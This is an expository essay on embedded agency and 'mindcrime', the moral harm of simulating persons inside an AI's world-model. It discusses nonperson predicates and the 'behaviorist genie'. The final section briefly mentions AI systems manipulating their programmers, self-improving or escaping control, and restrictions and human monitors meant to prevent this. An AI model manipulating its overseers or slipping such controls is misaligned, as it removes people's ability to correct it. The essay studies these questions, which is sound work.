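The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence for privileged access "mixed". For the deflationary argument, it matters more that models can be highly capable while knowing little about themselves in particular. The experiments don't test the claim about goals, because none gave a model different final goals or a chance to tamper with its own world-model. They also don't show that a theory of self-knowledge is unnecessary. If a model's account of how it would behave mostly describes AI assistants in general, a developer needs some other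 basis for predicting that particular model's behavior.

### Capable systems without a settled theory

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes the success of language models as evidence against the older idea that self-reference is central to intelligence. Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* led many readers to expect that self-reference, in the form of "strange loops", would be the key to intelligence. Roger Penrose, who argued that AI could never work, also thought self-reference was central, because Gödel's theorem supposedly showed that human minds could do something no program could.

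Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, points out that developers have built systems that outperform most people at most intellectual tasks defined well enough to judge, without having to build in self-reference. The models can discuss themselves, just as they can discuss Pokémon or plate tectonics, because they learned to discuss almost anything. He compares this to electronic computers, which can run programs on their own code although nobody designed them specifically for that. In his view, the old ideas that turned out to be right were about prediction and compression.

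Aaronson grants that a follower of Hofstadter could say strange loops emerge during training, but doubts that anyone who hadn't read the book would find this a useful way to think about language models. One reader objected that Hofstadter meant to explain consciousness, not intelligence. Aaronson's argument doesn't depend on which one Hofstadter meant, because Aaronson leaves open whether consciousness has something to do with self-reference.

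His observation is strong evidence that designers can get intelligence without building in self-reference. It also counts against the view that circularity stops embedded systems from becoming highly capable. But he excludes the loop in which a model's output becomes part of its next input, because he regards it as ordinary feedback. An embedded agent's main difficulty is a loop of this general kind, since its outputs affect the world it has to predict. Systems that contain such loops have succeeded, but that doesn't show that they always will or what goals they will end up pursuing.

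The forum post *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* argues that self-models will become richer as AI systems improve, because a system that deals with people has to predict what they expect of it, and so has to represent itself. The post defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true if the system believes it. For example, someone who believes "I grab that glass of water" will then do it. It defines a goal as an outcome that the system expects and that depends on the system's actions, such as "I will be hydrated".

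On this account, a system's goals are some of its predictions, so there is no separate value function to which its world-model could give false information. But the definition doesn't determine which goals the system will have. "I grab the glass" and "I leave it on the table" could both be self-fulfilling, like the forecasts about the bank. The post suggests that built-in biases towards certain beliefs determine which goals the system has, and acknowledges that the theory still lacks a full mathematical model. One open question is how to resolve the circular dependencies if the system consists of smaller predictors that predict one another.

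Developers have made AI systems much more capable without answering questions that Demski and Garrabrant raised in 2019. This is good evidence that they didn't need the answers to build such systems, but much weaker evidence that they can tell without them how a system will behave in untested circumstances or after it has changed itself.

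## Whether world-models contain minds that matter morally

The computations inside a world-model might matter morally in themselves, though developers usually judge the model by its predictions and by what the AI does with them. Mindcrime is moral harm that an AI does within its own computations, which it could do without harming anything in the outside world. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of an AI that contains trillions of suffering conscious beings.

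Bostrom discusses this problem, known as mindcrime, in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on the book, gives the example of an AI that simulates people to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys the simulations. One reader remarked that mindcrime differs from the other disasters in the same chapter because humanity would survive it and it could happen again.

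Arbital distinguishes four forms:

- An AI's model of a human being might be detailed enough to be a person. Ordinary tasks could lead to this, since even following the instructions for a toaster oven involves working out what their writer meant.
- An AI might simulate whole civilizations, for example to judge whether one of them is simulating it.
- Part of the AI might be conscious. The most efficient program for allocating memory, say, might turn out to be an agent with its own self-model. If such programs felt no pleasure or pain, the AI would be ending lives without causing suffering.
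- An AI that is thinking about how to redesign itself might run models of its possible future versions, and some of those versions might be conscious.

A model of a man called Fred raises the problem of mindcrime if the model is itself someone who matters morally, even if it isn't Fred. The question of whether we live in a simulation is different, because it depends on whether a simulated person could have the same experiences as we do.

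### From prediction to persons

In this argument, a person is any being that matters morally for its own sake, whatever the properties are that make it matter.

1. Some computations would be persons.
2. The most accurate way to predict a person may be to run such a computation.
3. A capable agent that lives among people considers very many hypotheses about them, and stops running the ones that fail.
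4. The agent may therefore create and end very many persons.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post *Nonperson Predicates* supports the second premise with the history of astronomy. Early astronomers predicted the planets' positions with circles upon circles that looked little like the solar system. Later astronomers calculated how a simplified version of each planet would move from moment to moment, accurately enough to deduce the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the motion of Uranus. These later models predicted better because they resembled the planets more closely. Similarly, the model that best predicts everything a person says, including about their own consciousness, may have to reproduce much of what happens in that person's mind.

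The number of simulated minds could be very large because an agent can consider many hypotheses about each person. Suppose an AI runs 1,000 detailed models of each of 8 billion people, each for one simulated minute. That is 8 trillion minutes, or about 15 million years, of experience. Arbital says that mindcrime could be a disaster orders of magnitude larger than all human tragedy so far, but smaller than the loss of humanity's whole future.

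### Whether a computation can be a person

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) accept the first premise. They hold that a silicon computer could be conscious if it ran the right kind of computation, and that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be. The objection is that consciousness may depend on what a brain is made of, or on something else that a computation leaves out. If so, a simulated pain might not hurt, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet.

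One reply is that a being may matter without being conscious. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that AI systems could have moral standing even if they can never have any experiences, and that the debate about sentience has distracted philosophers from this possibility. It notes, however, that Jeff Sebo's *The Moral Circle* (2025) bases the moral status of AI mainly on consciousness or sentience, and gives only a low but not negligible chance that beings without consciousness matter too. This reply alone is therefore unlikely to persuade someone who rejects the first premise because they think computers can't be conscious.

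The other reply appeals to uncertainty. Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, imagines two pest exterminators who have sealed a building and are about to release poison gas. One thinks he hears knocking inside but admits, when asked, that it could have been the wind. The other tells him to start. Going ahead would plainly be reckless.

How much caution is appropriate depends on how likely it is that a world-model contains a conscious mind. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) gives a probability of about 60% that large simulations containing conscious minds will become feasible if technology keeps advancing over the next century. If they do, he gives a probability of about 40% that people will run them on a large scale without believing that the minds inside are conscious. The probability of both is therefore about 24%. These are one philosopher's rough judgements,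 and they concern simulations of at least tens of thousands of minds, not hypotheses that an AI considers privately. But they show that someone can seriously doubt that simulations containing conscious minds will become feasible and still take the risk seriously.

The argument is mainly about future systems. According to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), digital minds are still largely hypothetical. Current AI systems could matter morally only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems meet those theories' requirements in a way that isn't obvious.

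Asking a model whether it is conscious would not settle the matter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that developers could train AI systems to deny being sentient, whether or not they are. A model of Fred would instead be biased toward claiming consciousness, because the AI keeps the models that best predict what Fred would say, and Fred would say that he is conscious. A detailed simulation of his mind and a table of his past remarks would both give that answer.

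### Whether good predictions need detailed minds

The usual objection to the second premise is that coarse models often predict people well enough. Lloyd's wife could predict his restaurant order without simulating his brain. A forecaster can predict whether a bank will fail by using a curve of how depositors as a group react to each forecast, without modelling any one of them. A more detailed model takes extra computation that the agent could use for something else.

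Arbital accepts part of this. An efficient model might use a probability distribution over the many ways a person could be, without ever representing one exact person. An AI that had learned enough to model human minds in detail might also have learned to do so without brute-force simulation.

Yudkowsky replies that nobody knows whether this would prevent the model from being conscious. Even a part that the model's designer calls "abstract" is physically part of a working system, and the whole system might be sentient. Simulating a mind probably doesn't require simulating every neuron, so a model could leave out a lot of detail and still be a person.

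This is a good answer to someone who is sure that coarse models are safe, but it doesn't show that such models are likely to be persons. The second premise is most plausible for an agent with unlimited computing power, such as AIXI, whose hypotheses include programs that compute entire worlds and everyone in them. A real agent has limited computing power, and nobody knows how much it would need before detailed simulation became its best option.

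Human imagination is some evidence for the objection. People predict what their friends will do, and novelists invent characters who suffer, but few would say that either activity creates another person. The same might not be true of a more capable mind. Bostrom and Shulman think a contented digital actor could permissibly play a character in pain, but they make an exception for "method acting" in which the actor's internal model of the character suffers while the actor itself feels nothing unpleasant.

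### Reasoning about a program without running it

We have good reasons to expect a capable AI to run simulations. Saad observes that they would help a superintelligent system pursue many goals, for instance by letting it predict human behaviour or test its options before choosing one. But an agent can consider a hypothesis without running it. It can tell from a program's last line that the program will turn left, and FairBot can prove that its opponent will cooperate without having to simulate that opponent.

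A commenter on *Nonperson Predicates* suggested on these grounds that designers should forbid certain methods of considering a hypothesis rather than the hypothesis itself. The AI could then study the mathematical properties of a model of Fred as long as it didn't run the model. Yudkowsky agreed that this was an important distinction.

It weakens the third premise but doesn't remove the problem. Lloyd's theorem shows that no general method can predict every decision faster than the decider makes it, so for some questions about Fred the AI might have no faster method than running the model. Reasoning is also a computation. A proof of what Fred will do that works through his thoughts one at a time contains much the same steps as a simulation, and it is unclear why writing them as a proof would make a moral difference.

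An abstract theory can also make it hard to see where machines are being run. An agent with a reflective oracle never runs the machines it asks about, but the program that approximates the oracle does. If some of those machines were persons, the program would be running parts of their lives.

### Whether ending a model does harm

Another commenter asked Yudkowsky why deleting a conscious model would be cruel if it died painlessly and would never have existed otherwise. Someone answered that by this reasoning parents could painlessly kill their children. The first commenter accepted that conclusion but said he didn't live by it. Most people would instead conclude that the reasoning is wrong, at least for beings who have plans and want to go on living. The comparison is less convincing for a model that exists for a second and has no idea of its future. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness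 Research* (2025) treats it as a difficult question whether destroying an AI that matters morally is comparable to killing an animal.

An AI could avoid the question by storing its models instead of deleting them, so that someone could restart them later. Storage would not prevent suffering while the models run. Arbital therefore adds a second condition, that the modelled people be happy or at least not suffer. An AI that has to predict unhappy people accurately could not easily meet that condition.

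### The problem without the loop, and the loop without the problem

Mindcrime doesn't require circularity, since none of the four steps in the argument involves self-reference. Suppose Alexei's video game contains a town of simulated people, and he wants to predict who will win its election for mayor. He makes 1,000 copies of the town with slightly different settings, runs them all on a second computer, counts the winners and deletes the copies. Nobody in the town learns of his forecast, and the town doesn't contain Alexei or either computer, so the forecast can't affect the result. But if the simulated people are persons, he has still created 1,000 towns full of them and then deleted them.

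Self-reference is not sufficient for a mind that matters morally either. The two-line Python quine describes itself completely, and running it harms nobody. Some theories of consciousness do give self-representation a central place, and Bostrom and Shulman note that many existing theories, read literally, imply that extremely simple systems could be conscious to some degree. They answer that those theories or readings could be wrong, and that a significant degree of consciousness requires significant computation and complexity, both of which the quine lacks.

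Circularity and mindcrime can therefore occur separately, although the forum commenter thought circularity was mostly a matter of avoiding mindcrime. An embedded agent may still have motives that an outside observer lacks for modelling minds.

### Agents that model each other's modelling

Suppose an AI is negotiating with Fred, whose offer depends on what he thinks the AI will accept. An accurate model of Fred has to include his idea of the AI, which may include an idea of what the AI thinks of him. If the AI considers 100 versions of Fred, each of those considers 100 versions of the AI, and each of those considers 100 versions of Fred, there are 1,010,100 models in all.

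Most of these nested models would not be persons. Fred has only a rough idea of the AI, so an accurate model of Fred contains only that rough idea. Persons would appear at the inner levels only if the agents at the outer levels could simulate minds in detail, as two superintelligent AIs might.

The loop can also be easy to handle without modeling any minds in detail. The surveyor, for example, can predict the contrary builders from the single rule that they build wherever her map doesn't show a road.

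Circularity has a clearer role when an AI models civilizations that may be simulating it. An AI that reasons about what causes its observations has to consider that it might be in a simulation. It may also care about the effects of its decisions within such simulations. According to Arbital, either consideration could lead the AI to imagine distant civilizations in such detail that the imagined beings might be persons. An AI that was sure no other agent was simulating it would lack both motives. It might still model aliens to explain why humans have never seen any, so even this form of mindcrime can occur without circularity.

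### The agent's own future states

An AI that considers redesigning itself may model each new version to predict how it would behave. If some of those versions would be persons, running detailed models of them could create thousands of persons, even though the developers had succeeded in building an AI that isn't one. Arbital points out that minds hidden inside a system in this way could far outnumber the single conscious AI that people usually worry about creating.

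An embedded agent has a special reason to study its own successors, because it will become one of them. But an outside engineer who tested AI designs by simulating them would face the same moral problem.

Detailed simulation is also a poor way for an agent to predict its own decisions, because the answer would come too late. Better theories of trust between an agent and its successors could reduce mindcrime, since an agent that can certify a new design by proof has less need to try it out.

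### Counting nested copies

If a universe contains a complete simulation of itself, the people in the simulation do everything that the people outside do, as in Wolpert's example. Whether the simulation adds to the total amount of experience depends on how one counts. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one, but in a footnote they limit this to *independent* runs. A copy inside a self-simulation is not clearly independent of the run that contains it, because the containing run carries out each of the copy's steps. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a study of expert forecasts, also treats parallel instances of one program as a case where minds may be difficult to count.

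Suppose that every copy does count, and that the amount of experience is proportional to the number of steps simulated. If each simulation runs ten times slower than the world that contains it, then after 1,000 steps in the outermost world the copies have been through 100, 10 and 1. They add 111 steps, or about 11%. In general, if each layer gets a share $r$ of the steps of the layer above it, all the inner layers together add at most

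$$r+r^2+r^3+\cdots=\frac{r}{1-r}$$

times the experience in the outermost layer. A share of one half would at most double the total.

The same limit applies to agents that model each other's modelling, because each inner model runs on part of the computing power that its outer model uses. The negotiating AI could have a million third-level versions of Fred, but they could not contain a million times as much experience as one detailed first-level version unless the AI used at least a million times as much computation on them. On these assumptions, the scale of mindcrime depends mainly on how much computing power the AI uses for detailed models of minds, and nesting adds little unless simulated agents spend much of their own time simulating others.

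### Tests that clear computations as safe

To avoid mindcrime, an AI's designers would like to know which computations are persons. Yudkowsky proposed a less demanding goal, a nonperson predicate, which is a test that returns 0 for "definitely not a person" and 1 for "don't know". It never returns 0 for a computation that is a person, but it may return 1 for some that are not.

| | Test returns 0 | Test returns 1 |
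|---|---|---|
| The computation is a person | Never allowed | Correct |
| The computation is not a person | Correct, and the AI may run it | Allowed, but the AI can't use it |

The AI would run only the computations that the test clears. The designers wouldn't need a full theory of consciousness, only a way to recognise some things that certainly lack it. They could use several such tests together, since a 0 from any one of them is enough to clear a computation. But then each test must never give a person a 0, because a single faulty test could let a person through.

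A test that always returns 1 never mistakenly clears a person, but it is useless because it clears nothing. *Nonperson predicate* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the similar example of a test that clears only rocks. A useful test has to clear enough computations for designers to build a capable AI from them. Those computations include models of humans that are good enough for the AI's work, and models of the AI's own future versions.

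One commenter on the original post pointed out that people disagree about whether personhood has a sharp boundary. A nonperson predicate can handle this by returning 1 for every unclear case, but this leaves the AI with fewer models it can use.

### Why such a test is hard to build

The first obstacle is philosophical. To establish that a model of Fred is not a person, the designers need to know a property that every person must have and the model lacks. One commenter proposed approving only functions that never apply the same step repeatedly to their own output, which would allow "one or two matrix multiplications". Even if this rule is safe, it excludes nearly every simulation, because a simulation computes each moment from the one before.

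Designers also can't clear programs by general type. A class of programs is Turing-complete if its members can carry out any computation, given suitable starting data. If some computation is a person, every such class includes a program that carries it out, so a test that cleared the whole class would clear the person too. Arbital gives the seemingly harmless example of programs that model gravity in a solar system. An enormous arrangement of moving bodies could in principle work as a computer, and that computer could run a person. A test could still clear a particular simulation of two planets, but it would have to examine each case or limit the size and starting conditions of the cases it clears.

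Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a useful test, since the test can return "don't know" as often as necessary. But a test that uses only a program's outputs might measure the wrong thing. Programs $A$ and $A'$ operated the lamp in the same way but did very different amounts of computation to decide when to press the switch. If personhood depends on how a program works, two models of Fred could make identical predictions even though only one was a person.

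A third obstacle comes from the AI's search for accuracy. Suppose it has 10,000 candidate models of Fred, and the 1,000 most accurate are all persons. A test that rejects 995 of these wrongly clears only 0.5% of them. But an AI that always uses the most accurate model it is allowed to will choose one of the five that passed. Arbital raises the concern that an AI prevented from modelling people directly would in this way end up with a "gravitational model" that secretly encodes a human.

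The test is itself a computation, and Butnaru, a commenter on Arbital, noticed that running it must not cause mindcrime. If the test runs a program to check whether the program is conscious, any harm has already begun by the time the test returns "don't know". Other ways of analysing a complicated program might also create persons as a by-product, and not necessarily the ones the program would have created.

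Asking an AI to work out what counts as a person may be unsafe. If people ask it to predict what they would conclude after thinking about consciousness for a thousand years, it may simulate them thinking, and the simulations might themselves be people. The AI would then need the answer before it could safely look for it. This problem is also circular, but it concerns the order in which developers solve problems rather than an agent's place in the world.

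A commenter on Arbital doubted that the problem is so circular. An AI with only a rough understanding of someone's views could tell that they would object to a detailed simulation of themselves. It could avoid such cases, ask people about borderline ones, and proceed with anything clearly harmless. The commenter added that a powerful AI without this ability would be dangerous for other reasons. The reply was that even long recordings of a person explaining their views might leave the AI confused about how to apply those explanations to computer programs. The proposal seems workable for obvious cases, such as a literal simulation of a named person, but it gives less protection against a model that nobody would recognise as a person by looking at it.

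### Agents that don't model minds in detail

Designers could instead try to keep the AI from modelling minds, except with simple kinds of model that they are confident are safe. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes such a system, using "genie" to mean an AI that carries out limited tasks for its users. This AI might understand materials and machines extremely well while knowing little about people, other AIs or itself. The restriction is meant to prevent mindcrime and to make it harder for the AI to manipulate its programmers or improve itself.

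The restriction is hard to enforce. The AI would need to reliably notice whenever it was starting to model a person, even indirectly, and people affect almost everything around them. Arbital discusses having human monitors approve each new subject before the AI models it. If the AI sent one request a second, the monitors would have to check 86,400 a day.

Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models*, give mindcrime as one of several reasons to develop AI that doesn't model humans. They also say that such an AI would struggle to work out what its users want from an incomplete instruction. Even tasks that seem neutral involve people. For example, an AI that designs a city's transport system could use records of how many passengers board at each station, but it would have little basis for predicting how passengers would respond to a change unlike any in the records. They add that copying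 some features of human thought may be the best way to do certain tasks.

They suggest that an AI trained in automatically generated environments would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Developers of language models train them on human text instead.

If the restriction covers the AI's model of itself, the AI can no longer make some other predictions. A coarse record of what usually happens next is enough to stop a system from repeatedly pressing a button that disables it, and nobody would suppose that such a record is a person. But the AI couldn't use the record to predict how a new version of its program would behave, or how much electricity its own reasoning would use on an unfamiliar problem. A designer who wants to prevent self-improvement would intend the first of these losses.

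A commenter on *Behaviorist genie* thought it would be shocking if anyone accepted such a large loss of effectiveness for the sake of safety. The commenter also argued that if thinking about people is enough to make an AI dangerous, its design must have a deep flaw that would cause trouble anyway. The first point is a serious practical difficulty, especially for competing developers. The second applies to manipulation and loss of control but not to mindcrime, because an AI that did exactly what its users wanted could still run models that suffer.
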